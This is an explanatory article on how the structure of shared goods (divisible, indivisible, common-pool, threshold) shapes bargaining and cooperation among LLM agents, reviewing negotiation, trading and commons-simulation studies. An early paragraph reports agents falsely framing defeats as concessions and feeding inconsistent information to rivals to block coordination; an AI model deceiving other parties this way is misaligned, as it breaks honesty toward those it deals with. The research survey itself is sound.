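# How the structure of shared goods shapes cooperation and bargaining among AI agents

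## Kinds of shared good and the games built on them

LLM agents are large language models that choose actions or send messages on someone's behalf. When several of them work for different people, they end up sharing things such as computing time, money, and rules that bind everybody. Economists and game theorists have studied sharing among humans for most of a century, and much of what they found depends on what kind of thing people share. For example, people who share a fishery have to cooperate to avoid overfishing, while people who share a lighthouse have to cooperate to fund it.

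Suppose three small firms rent one computing cluster together, and each leaves the details to its own agent. The agents have to divide six overnight slots, Monday to Saturday. They have to set one retention period, from 0 to 90 days, for the logs that all three firms write to the same disk. And they have to raise $900 for a monitoring tool that all three would use.

The slots go to waste if the agents never agree. Even if they do agree, some value can be lost, as when the firm with a Tuesday deadline gets Friday night and a firm that could have waited gets Monday.

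The firms can't divide the retention period among themselves, because whatever number the agents pick applies to all three. One firm wants 7 days for privacy, and another wants 90 for debugging. The agents can deadlock, or they can settle near the midpoint of 48 days, which may be useless to the firm that cares most.

All three agents agree that the tool is worth buying. But if two of them put in $300 each and the third puts in $250, hoping that somebody else will cover the rest, the total is $50 short of the price and they don't get the tool at all. A retention period that is a few days off, by contrast, does very little harm.

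A fourth problem arises because all three agents call the same online service through an API (the interface that lets one program use another), and the service limits the total rate of calls. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this situation as its motivating case. Each agent can consume aggressively for its own user or hold back. If too many consume aggressively, throttling slows everyone down, and the agents have no channel for agreeing on norms of use. The paper also describes a real case in which crawlers gathering training data for language models competed so hard for pages on small code-hosting sites that some of the sites went down.

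*SCARCE* (2026), an experimental study of coding agents that negotiate over contested slots, classifies the moves open to them. An agent may yield its place to a rival that is close to a deadline, which helps the group. An agent that has lost the bidding may describe its defeat as a concession, a claim it can make without giving anything up and that the others cannot easily check. An agent can also open separate channels to two rivals and give them inconsistent information so that they fail to coordinate.

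### Rivalry and exclusion

A good is rivalrous if one agent's use of it leaves less for the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a grain of rice, which Sally cannot eat once Bob has eaten it. It contrasts this with a Bruckner symphony, which Sally can enjoy without taking anything from Bob. A good is excludable if somebody can keep others from using it. A streetlight is not excludable, because the neighbour who pays for it cannot stop others on the street from using its light.

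The modern idea of rivalry goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 defined a collective consumption good as one that everyone enjoys in common because no one's consumption subtracts from anyone else's. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) credits Samuelson with both rivalry and excludability. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, credits Richard Musgrave with combining the two properties in a single definition, which he first used in 1969.

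Samuelson distinguished private goods, such as food, which are rivalrous and excludable, from public goods, such as national defence, which are neither. In 1965 James Buchanan added club goods, which members can share without using them up and can keep others from using. In 1977 Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and groundwater basins, which run down with use, as private goods do, but are hard to keep people away from. The Ostroms also treated rivalry and excludability as matters of degree, whereas earlier writers had treated each as either present or absent.

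That last change matters for software, where an operator can often exclude users by editing one line in a configuration file. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) argues that whether a good is excludable depends on the technology and institutions of the moment. Radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology made it easier to stop people from tuning in. Similarly, the rate-limited API is a common-pool resource when the firms share one limit, but if the operator gives each firm its own quota, it becomes three private allotments and no firm can slow down another. An operator who can set separate quotas may find that easier than making the agents more considerate.

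The computing slots are a shared good only until they are allocated. Once an agent has won Monday night, its firm uses the slot and excludes the other two firms, so an allocated slot is a private good. The collective goods are the undivided pool of six slots and the extra value that a good division creates.

The retention period is a public good, because applying a 30-day rule to one firm takes nothing from the others, and no firm can opt out. Some firms may dislike the rule, but according to *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, the orthodox definition allows the enjoyment everyone gets from a public good to be positive or negative. All firms get the same retention period whatever length they wanted, so they disagree about its length and hardly at all about who pays.

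Whether the monitoring tool is a public good or a club good depends on its licence. If anyone on the cluster can open it, it is a public good, and a firm that paid nothing benefits as much as the others. It is a club good if the vendor gives logins only to firms that paid, which mostly removes the temptation not to pay. The threshold game that Willis and colleagues give to language models assumes open access, because everyone gets the benefit once enough players contribute.

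### Divisibility and the threshold

The two-by-two classification leaves out two properties that matter to agents trying to reach a deal. The first is divisibility. A good is divisible if the agents can split it or set it at any point on a scale. Dollars are divisible, and so for practical purposes are days of retention, but a computing slot is not. Divisibility lets agents compromise when a negotiation stalls. An agent that asked for 60 days of retention can accept 55, but an agent that asked for Monday's computing slot either gets it or doesn't.

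A threshold is a minimum total below which the good does not appear at all. For two contributors, Bob and Sally, and a good $G$ that costs $c$, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes the rule as

$$G = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g_{\text{Bob}} + g_{\text{Sally}} \ge c \\ 0 & \text{if } g_{\text{Bob}} + g_{\text{Sally}} < c \end{cases}$$

where $g$ is what each of them puts in. A linear public good has no such step, and each unit that anyone contributes raises everybody's benefit a little. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, the game doubles every contribution and splits the result equally among the players. In a group of four, a player who contributes 1 gets 0.5 back and creates 2 for the group. Giving nothing is therefore tempting whatever the others do. With a threshold, most single contributions change nothing, and the one that completes the total changes everything.

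### Surplus, efficiency and equilibrium

All of these are mixed-motive situations, in which the agents want some of the same things, such as a deal or a working API, but have opposed interests over who gets what or who pays. The baseline for measuring how well they do is the disagreement outcome, which is what each party gets if they reach no deal. The joint surplus is the total gain of all parties over that baseline. If the slots earn nothing when idle and $1,200 under some division, the joint surplus of that division is $1,200, even if one firm gets nearly all of it.

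An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain from a change without somebody else losing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) places the play of 41 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on a scale from 0 at the Pareto optimum to 1 at the Nash equilibrium.

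When agents each act in their own interest, the outcome can be much worse for all of them than if they had cooperated. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. If both contribute, each pays 75 and gains 25. If only Bob contributes, he pays the full 150 and loses 50, while Sally listens for free and gains 100. If neither contributes, both get 0. Bob does better by refusing whatever Sally does, since he gets 100 instead of 25 if she contributes and 0 instead of −50 if she doesn't. The same is true for Sally, so the only equilibrium is for neither to contribute, although each would gain 25 if both did.

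Efficiency does not determine who should pay. If Bob pays for everything, the outcome is also Pareto efficient, because any change would make Sally worse off, and the joint surplus is 50, the same as when they split the bill.

Free-riding means enjoying a shared good while leaving its cost to others. Musgrave set out the argument in a long footnote in 1939, when, as Desmarais-Tremblay notes, the behaviour still seemed odd. An earlier writer had called people who acted this way a "pathological group", and Musgrave assumed only for the sake of argument that everyone belonged to it. By the middle of the century, many economists considered free-riding rational.

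Suppose instead that Bob and Sally can each pay either 75 or nothing, so neither can cover the other's half. If Sally pays, Bob gains 25 by paying and 0 by refusing, so he should pay. Both paying is therefore an equilibrium. Neither paying is also an equilibrium, because a single payment of 75 buys nothing and is lost if there is no refund. Bob has no reason to free-ride, but he needs some confidence that Sally will pay. In larger groups, the temptation to free-ride returns when the group can reach the minimum without one member's payment.

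The choice of other players also matters. In self-play, every player is a copy of the same model. In mixed play, different models meet, or a model meets scripted partners. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested six models both ways and called mixed play "cross-play". An agent that always gives way can look perfectly cooperative among its own copies, while playing a different opponent can reveal how easy it is to exploit. Copies of one model can still play differently if their instructions differ. Willis and colleagues have each model write strategies under "collective" and "selfish" instructions, then put both kinds of strategy into one group.

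### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash equilibrium describes players who each choose alone. When they can make a binding agreement there are usually many deals that beat no deal, and some rule has to pick one out. The mathematician John Nash, after whom economists named the equilibrium, proposed a separate rule for this. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, selects the feasible deal with the largest product of gains:

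$$\max \; (u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2), \qquad u_1 \ge d_1,\; u_2 \ge d_2$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values of the deal to the two parties, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the values of their disagreement outcomes.

Nash derived the product from three conditions. The parties never settle for a deal if another would be better for both of them. If their situations are symmetrical, their gains are equal. And removing deals they would not have chosen does not change their choice.

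He also assumed that any mixture of two deals is a possible deal, since the parties can always choose between the deals by tossing a weighted coin. This allows the theory to cover indivisible goods. For example, two agents who both want Monday night can agree to draw lots for it, which gives each an expected share.

The proof starts by rescaling both parties' gains so that the deal with the largest product is at (1, 1), which is allowed because utility has no natural unit. No possible deal then has gains that sum to more than 2, because some mixture of such a deal with (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. All the possible deals therefore fit inside a large square that treats the two parties alike and has one side along the line where the gains sum to 2. If every point in the square were available, the first two conditions would pick (1, 1). By the third condition, removing the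 unavailable points doesn't change that choice.

Nash's example is barter without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In the solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gives up things worth 8 to him and receives things worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up things worth 4 to him and receives things worth 9, a gain of 5. The product of their gains is 60, and the sum, or joint surplus, is 17.

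Bill and Jack could make a surplus of 18 instead of 17. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, their gains would be 14 and 4, which add up to 18 but multiply to only 56. Under the Nash solution, the surplus is one unit smaller, but Jack gains one unit more. With money, they would not need to give up any surplus. If a unit of money is worth one unit of utility to each, Bill can keep the ball and pay Jack 5, and both gain 9.

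Nash assumed bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. Agents that work for different users will often differ in skill, and they may have good reason to hide what their users want. Nash's bargaining solution is therefore more useful for judging their deals than for predicting them.

### Four structures compared

These properties combine into four structures. Item allocation is bargaining over who gets which of several indivisible items. A shared stock is a rivalrous, often renewable resource that all agents can draw on. Divisible compromise is bargaining over common terms that the parties can set anywhere on a scale and that apply to everyone. Threshold provision is the funding of a shared good that is provided only if contributions reach a minimum total. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) covers three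 of the four with games of item allocation, treaty bargaining and participatory budgeting. The shared stock differs from those three because agents can start using it, and ruining it, before they communicate or agree on anything.

| Structure | Is the good rivalrous? | Is it divisible? | Without agreement or restraint | Typical way to lose value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item allocation (computing slots) | Yes, and each item becomes private once somebody holds it | No, items go whole to one party | Each party falls back on its disagreement outcome, and items may lie idle | Items go to parties that value them less, or talks collapse |
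| Shared stock (a rate-limited API, a fishery) | Yes | Yes, agents can draw more or less | Heavy use slows the service or depletes the stock for everyone | Each agent takes a little too much, too early |
| Divisible compromise (a data-retention period) | No, the same terms apply to all | Yes, any point on the scale | No common terms, and the existing situation continues | Deadlock, or a midpoint that ignores who cares most about which term |
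| Threshold provision (a jointly funded tool) | No, if access is open to all | Contributions are, the good is not | The total falls short and nobody gets the good | Contributions stop just below the minimum, and without refunds the money is lost too |

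## Dividing indivisible items

A common test of item allocation is Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide a pool of books, hats and balls. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an experiment on LLM negotiators, gives each agent private point values that make the whole pool worth 10 points to each side. For example, a book might be worth 1 point to one agent, a hat 3 and a ball 1, while its opponent has different values. The agents must agree on who gets every item. Each then scores the value of the items it receives, but both score 0 if they fail to agree.

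In *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), a test suite of ten games for LLM agents, two players take turns proposing which items they want to keep. The game ends when one accepts the other's proposal, and both get nothing if they reach the turn limit without a deal. Neither player sees the other's values, so each has to work them out from the offers. Each also has a reason to hide its own values, because a partner who knows the least it would accept can offer no more than that.

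### How overlapping preferences create competition

Suppose two of the firms that share the computing cluster send their agents, A and B, to divide three nights. A's firm has an early deadline and values Monday at 6 points, Wednesday at 3 and Friday at 1. B's firm has a late deadline and values the same nights at 1, 3 and 6. The table lists all eight divisions, with A's points first and B's second. The last column shows the results if B's firm had the same early deadline and also valued the nights at 6, 3 and 1.

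| A gets | B gets | Different deadlines | Same deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three nights | Nothing | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Monday, Wednesday | Friday | 9 + 6 = 15 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| Monday, Friday | Wednesday | 7 + 3 = 10 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| Monday | Wednesday, Friday | 6 + 9 = 15 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Wednesday, Friday | Monday | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| Wednesday | Monday, Friday | 3 + 7 = 10 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
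| Friday | Monday, Wednesday | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Nothing | All three nights | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

With different deadlines, the best total is 15, which the agents reach when A takes Monday and B takes Friday, whoever takes Wednesday. With the same deadline, every division totals 10, so any change that helps one agent hurts the other by the same amount. A deal is still better than no deal, but trading cannot increase the total.

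The largest total comes from giving each item to whichever agent values it more. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two agents' values for item $i$, and each agent's values add up to 10, that total is

$$\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i) = 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |a_i - b_i|$$

The sum on the right measures how far apart the agents' values are. It is 0 for the firms with the same deadline. For the firms with different deadlines it is 10, which gives a total of 15. If A cared only about Monday and B only about Friday, the sum and the total would both be 20, and both agents could have everything they wanted. The more the agents' preferences overlap, the closer the game comes to a pure contest.

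*Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) reports that people playing Deal or No Deal reach agreement more often when they value the items differently, possibly because they are willing to give up items they care less about.

Overlap also affects whether a fair division exists. A division is envy-free if neither agent prefers the other's bundle. When the pool is worth 10 to each of two agents, that means each agent gets at least 5. Both 15-point divisions are envy-free, although one agent gets 9 and the other 6. With the same deadline, no division is envy-free, because the most even one gives 6 to one agent and 4 to the other.

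### An item that one side has to win

Even with different deadlines, A and B both want Wednesday, which is worth 3 to each of them. Whoever gets it scores 9, and the other scores 6. Each would score 7.5 if they could split the night in half, or if the winner could pay the other 1.5 in money worth a point per unit. They could also toss a coin for Wednesday, which would give each of them 7.5 on average. The coin toss is the Nash bargaining solution when the night can't be split and there is no money, because 7.5 × 7.5 is 56.25, while giving Wednesday to either agent outright yields 9 × 6, or 54. Deal or No Deal provides neither money nor a coin. Agents can take turns with Wednesday only if they meet repeatedly, like firms that divide the same nights every week.

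The stakes of the dispute depend on how much the agents value the contested item. If B valued the nights at 3, 6 and 1, A would take Monday, B would take Wednesday, and only Friday would be in dispute. The best divisions would be 7 to 6 or 6 to 7.

In many versions of the game, delay reduces what the players can get. Suppose each rejected offer lowers the value of all the items by 10%. A offers B 6 points, and B can refuse and hope for 9. B gets 8.1 points if A gives in after one round, 7.3 after two, 6.6 after three, and 5.9 after four, which is less than the original offer. So B gains by refusing if A gives in within three rounds. But A can reason the same way, and if both refuse for four rounds, the 15 points they could have shared shrink to 9.8.

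An outside option is what a party can get elsewhere if the talks fail. If B could rent computing time worth 7 points from another supplier, it would refuse any deal that gave it only 6. A, with no alternative, would have to give B Wednesday.

Suppose each agent has an outside option worth 7. Then no division of the three nights satisfies both, although the best total is 15 and the outside options add up to only 14. If they could split Wednesday, each could get 7.5 and they would agree, so indivisibility alone prevents a deal. A coin toss would make a deal possible only if the result were binding, because the loser would otherwise leave with its 7 points.

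### Accepting too early

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a trading game in which indivisibility hardly matters. Each of three players starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone and so works as money. Each player has a random private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for chips of each other colour. Because no chip is worth more than a dollar, players can divide the gains from trade quite finely. Agents that do badly in this game would therefore probably do badly with divisible goods too.

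On each turn, one player offers some chips of one colour for some chips of another. The other two decide at the same time whether to accept, and if both accept, one of them is picked at random. Each player makes three offers and at the end earns the increase in the value of its chips.

The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games with two, three or four colours. They then replayed the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents or Bayesian agents, hand-written programs that track how likely each possible value is for the other players' chips. Each group contained only one kind of player. Both language models date from May 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

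In one of the games, a player valued blue chips at $0.30 and red chips at $0.10. On the first turn it accepted nine blue chips for nine red ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn another player offered ten blue for ten red, which would have gained it $2.00, but it had only one red chip left. Qian and colleagues call this forced regret, when an earlier decision keeps a player from taking a better opportunity. They found high rates of it among LLM agents, which accepted most offers and so committed their chips early.

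Forced regret relies on hindsight. On the first turn, the player could not have known that a better offer was coming, and if it had waited for one that never came, it would have lost $1.80 trying to save $0.20. The measure shows that accepting early has a cost, but not that waiting would have earned more on average.

Someone selling oil by the litre could make the same mistake, since it requires only that trades are hard to reverse. But a cautious seller of small units has some protection, because it can sell part of its stock and keep the rest in case a better price comes along. An agent that holds Monday night must sell all of it or none. In Deal or No Deal, a single acceptance settles every item, so an agent that accepts a poor offer has no later turn to improve on it.

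### Missing profitable swaps

Suppose A and B agree that A gets Monday and Friday and B gets Wednesday. A scores 7 and B scores 3. If A swapped Friday for B's Wednesday, A would score 9 and B would score 6. Both would be better off, but an agent that looks only at its own score might accept 7.

To measure how many of these gains the chip traders missed, Qian and colleagues calculated the largest total gain that a planner who knew everyone's values could produce without making anyone worse off. The table shows how much of that gain each kind of group achieved with the basic prompts.

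| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

Bargaining can't be expected to be 100% efficient when traders' values are private. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can then guarantee both full efficiency and an incentive to be honest.

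The differences between humans and GPT-4o in the table could easily be due to chance, but the two traded very differently. In the three-colour game, when another player accepted its offer, a GPT-4o agent gave about 1.8 chips for each chip it received and gained $0.44 on average. Humans gave about one chip for each chip they received and gained $1.21. The Bayesian agents gave slightly less than one and gained $3.17.

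The total surplus doesn't show how generous GPT-4o was, because whatever one agent gave away, another agent in the same group received. A GPT-4o agent trading for a user against different opponents might give away just as much and get less back, but Qian and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

Some of the generosity may come from arithmetic errors. The prompt told the agents not to propose trades that lose money, yet in the two-colour game the Gemini agents lost about $0.30 on average on the offers that others accepted. Human players had a screen that calculated an offer's value before they sent it, whereas the basic prompt left that calculation to the model. Qian and colleagues also tried a refined prompt in which the model wrote several candidate offers and chose among them, but this made little difference.

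The Bayesian agents began by treating every possible value as equally likely. At each turn they made the offer with the highest expected gain to themselves, and after each response they ruled out the values it contradicted. For example, if a player refuses to give five blue chips for five green ones, it must value a blue chip at $0.50 or more. Other players often rejected their offers, but the trades that went through were large enough for these groups to come out ahead. However, they had an advantage because they assumed that every player accepts any trade that gains it money, and their opponents were copies programmed to do so.

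Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, two small models from 2025, did worse than GPT-4o. About 90% of their offers exchanged one chip for one other chip. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to its owner and $0.90 to another player. Trading one of these chips for a green one creates $0.70 of surplus, and trading all ten creates $7.00. With only nine turns in the game, players who trade one chip at a time miss most of the surplus.

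The chip traders missed these gains although their goods were nearly divisible. Indivisible items make the problem harder. Suppose A holds one night, worth 4 points to A and 6 to B. B holds two nights, each worth 3 to A and 2 to B. A would lose a point by swapping its night for either of B's. But if B traded both of its nights for A's, each agent would go from 4 points to 6.

If A could split its night, it could first trade half of it for one of B's nights. Each agent would gain 1 point, and each would gain another by trading the other half the same way. Agents that improve a deal in small steps would therefore reach the better deal without planning. When nights can't be split, no small step leads to that deal, so one of the agents has to think of the full trade of one night for two.

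### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent that knew the other side's values could look for such packages directly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tests whether LLM agents use this kind of knowledge. A buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car sale. Four are quantities: the price, delivery time, down payment and trade-in value. The other six are choices, such as the model, colour and warranty, and these behave like indivisible items. If the buyer wants a sedan and the seller would rather sell a truck, one of them has to give up their preferred model.

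Each agent had private weights for the terms. The researchers scored deals from 0 (no better for the agent than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract). In some negotiations, they gave one or both agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice on how to exploit them. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, on both sides.

Giving the seller a list of what the buyer wanted did not help the seller. Its average score went from 0.45 to 0.40, a drop that could be due to chance, while the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. These averages appear to cover only completed deals, and 22 of the 100 negotiations failed when the seller had the list, compared with 13 when neither side had a list. If failed negotiations count as 0, the buyer's average hardly changes (from 0.57 to 0.56) and the seller's drops from 0.39 to 0.31. Cosentino and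 colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, and the buyer again gained about 0.07 when only the seller had a list, while the seller gained nothing.

The informed agents, whose prompts listed the other side's priorities, had understood the list. By the middle of a negotiation, roughly 70% of the priorities they attributed to the other side in their written reasoning were correct. Agents without a list also did better than chance.

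But when agents conceded on one term, they usually gained nothing on the terms they cared about most. Sellers conceded the most. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got nearly the same price as sellers who didn't, with a difference of less than $1,000 on average.

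A car is either a sedan or a truck, so one side had to give way on the model. But the price was divisible and accounted for only 17% of the buyer's utility, so the seller could have asked for more money in exchange. The loser got nothing in return because of how the agents bargained, not because the model was indivisible. Conceding on one term in exchange for another is just as important when agents negotiate a treaty.

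Cosentino and colleagues then tried to make the agents bargain more reciprocally. Before each offer, an agent had to name something to concede, something to demand in return, and a package that combined them. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered free accessories in exchange for lowering the allowance to $5,000. Each offer was sensible on its own, but the seller's cancelled the buyer's demand.

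The plans did not make the deals more efficient. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, the average distance from the nearest Pareto-optimal deal was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it. The share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, but this may be noise, since negotiations with neither lists nor plans failed 13% of the time in one experiment and 5% in the other. The lists did help the two sides jointly, since the average distance was 0.084 without them.

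The prompts may have caused some of the giving. Both agents received prompts that included the line "Making a deal is important!" and, from the sixteenth turn on, urged them to converge. But buyers and sellers received the same encouragement, so it does not explain why the sellers gave up more. Informed agents also had instructions never to give away for free anything the other side valued.

### Yielding to a stubborn partner

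When A and B divide the three nights, the pair can reach 15 points only if one of them accepts 6. Accepting 6 is therefore not a mistake in itself, but it becomes a problem if the same agent gets 6 every time. This pattern is visible only over many games and against opponents that refuse to concede.

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, tested agents this way in a game where they divide items that each side values differently. They treated the choice of an agent as a move in a meta-game, a larger game in which each party picks an agent to negotiate for it and receives the payoff that agent earns against the other party's agent. The candidates were nine LLM variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and simple fixed rules, including a rigid strategy named Tough.

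The three nights illustrate the method. Suppose parties can choose between a stubborn agent that always insists on Wednesday and a flexible one that gives way to a stubborn opponent. A stubborn agent gets 9 against a flexible one, which gets 6. Two flexible agents decide by chance who gets Wednesday and average 7.5 each. Two stubborn agents never agree and get 0. If everyone else sends one type, a party does better by sending the other. The two types do equally well when one agent in five is stubborn, and each then averages 7.2. That is a little less than the 7.5 they would average if all were flexible, because 4% of meetings are between two stubborn agents and end without a deal.

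Smithline and colleagues estimated payoffs like these from play and looked for the equilibria. They then measured how much a party would lose by sending a particular agent into the equilibrium, and how envy-free and good for joint welfare the results were. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, were the hardest to exploit and also had the best combination of welfare and fairness. It makes sense for these qualities to go together when much of the value comes from finding the 15-point divisions. Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may hold out better.

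In the chip game, GPT-4o gave away far more chips than it received. Qian and colleagues warn that more aggressive opponents could exploit such an agent, but their agents never faced any. In the item game, which did include a stubborn opponent, GPT-4o was among the least exploitable agents. Making generous offers and giving in to pressure may be separate weaknesses, or the difference may come from the prompts and rules of the two games.

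Smithline and colleagues found that adding strategic guidance to the prompt step by step reduced blatant mistakes. The refined prompt in the chip game and the trade plans in the car negotiations were meant to produce better trades, which is harder, and neither led to a clear improvement.

Rigidity and weak resistance also appear where the good is fully divisible. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four LLMs in negotiations that included numerical offers. The people adapted to the situation, while the models fixed on one extreme of the range of possible agreements, whatever their bargaining power. Better models did not negotiate better in that study. However, Zhang and colleagues tested more than 30 models and found that more capable agents took more surplus from weaker ones. In the car negotiations, the final price of a sedan was much more closely related to the first price mentioned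 than to how much either side cared about price. An agent could probably exploit this by opening with an extreme number.

A stubborn agent can exploit its partner even when the good is divisible. It could demand 9 of 15 points, and a partner with no alternative would still do better by accepting 6 than by refusing. But the partner can concede a divisible good a little at a time and see whether the other side moves too, whereas it has to concede all 3 points of Wednesday night or none. Exploitation is also harder for an observer to notice with indivisible nights, because no 15-point deal over them can be more even than 9 to 6.

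## Drawing on a shared stock without an agreement

If an agent rejects a bad division of the three nights, the other side gets none of them either. An agent has no such veto over a shared stock, because the others can take from the stock without its consent. Whoever takes from the stock benefits at once, but less grows back, so everyone has less later.

### What heavy use costs, and when

Willis and colleagues use a stock rule simple enough to work by hand. In each round, $n$ agents face a stock $S$. An agent that restrains itself takes $S/2n$, and an agent that takes heavily gets twice that. The remainder $S'$ then regrows to

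$$S_{\text{next}} = \min\left(S' + 2S'\left(1 - \frac{S'}{k}\right),\; k\right)$$

where $k$ is the most the stock can hold. With four agents and a full stock of 16, restraint means taking 2 and heavy use means taking 4.

| Heavy users | Total taken | Left over | Stock in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

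An empty stock has nothing to grow from, so a single round in which all four take heavily ends the game for good.

Suppose one agent takes heavily in all 20 rounds of the game and the other three always hold back. By the formula, the heavy user collects about 46 units, compared with 40 if it had held back too. Each of the others collects 23 instead of 40. The heavy user does best early on, but from the thirteenth round its share of the shrunken stock is less than the 2 units a round it could have had by holding back.

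If a second agent also draws heavily, the stock dwindles towards zero and each of the two collects about 12 units. An agent with one rival that draws heavily would therefore do better to hold back and collect 23. At least among agents that never change their behaviour, heavy use benefits one of them only if the others hold back.

Nobody will use whatever grows back after the last round, so the group's total is largest if everyone holds back for 19 rounds and then takes everything in the twentieth. Agents that know when the game ends therefore have a reason to drain the stock, and to start before the others do.

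### Groups that empty the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that much of the research on LLM agents and shared stocks builds on. Five copies of one model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time. The simulation then reveals who caught what, the agents talk freely, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends. A full run lasts 12 months.

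The group can safely take half the stock each month, because the other half doubles and replaces it. If the lake starts full, each agent can catch 10 tons a month, or 120 tons over the year. Agents that empty the lake in the first month get 20 tons each and nothing afterwards, so even an agent that cares only about its own catch should want the lake to last.

Piatti and colleagues used two other settings with the same arithmetic, sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river. They ran 15 models, the newest from 2024, five times in each setting. Groups of GPT-4o agents kept the resource from running out for the whole year in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. The other models in the main comparison never did, and most of them used up the resource in the first month. Results were better in the fishery than in the other two settings,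 possibly because the agents had only one quantity to track.

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran the fishery three times with each model. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived every run. This fits the original result, because the 53% also averages in the two harder settings. DeepSeek-V3, which they added, also survived every run. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the Llama models failed within two months.

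A group can also preserve the fish stock but catch much less than it could. In the reproduction, GPT-4-turbo agents caught the full 120 tons each, while GPT-4o agents caught only 71.

Part of the difficulty is that the agents cannot talk until after the first harvest, so a group that takes everything in the first month never gets to discuss a limit. This mattered when Curvo and colleagues mixed models, because GPT-4o-mini agents typically took too much in the first month and cut back after other agents objected. In one exchange, a GPT-4o-mini agent had taken 20 tons. A DeepSeek-V3 agent pointed out that this was more than the others had caught and proposed that each agent take 10. The GPT-4o-mini agent agreed on condition that everyone else did the same.

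Such talk helped only if enough fish were left. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted the year. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run in three lasted the year, and with three or more GPT-4o-mini agents, none did. Even one overfisher could be too many, since a group of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent collapsed after about four months.

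Two papers from 2026 still use GovSim. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* runs it with GPT-4.1 and three other models, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* uses it to study self-governance.

### Running down a reserve

Many GovSim groups crash immediately. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), agents can drain a shared reserve gradually while each request looks reasonable. Four copies of one model each manage the electricity of a customer that also generates power. Each customer has 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night. It can store the surplus in a private battery, which leaves it 2.75 kWh short. The agent can request that amount from the shared reserve or switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. Anything still missing comes from the grid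 at a high cost.

The prompt instructed each agent to keep its own supply going throughout the run. It included a warning that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. It regrows fastest at that level and not at all when it is empty or full. Together the four agents are short by 11 kWh per round. The researchers varied only the speed of regrowth, setting its peak above, at or below 11 kWh per round.

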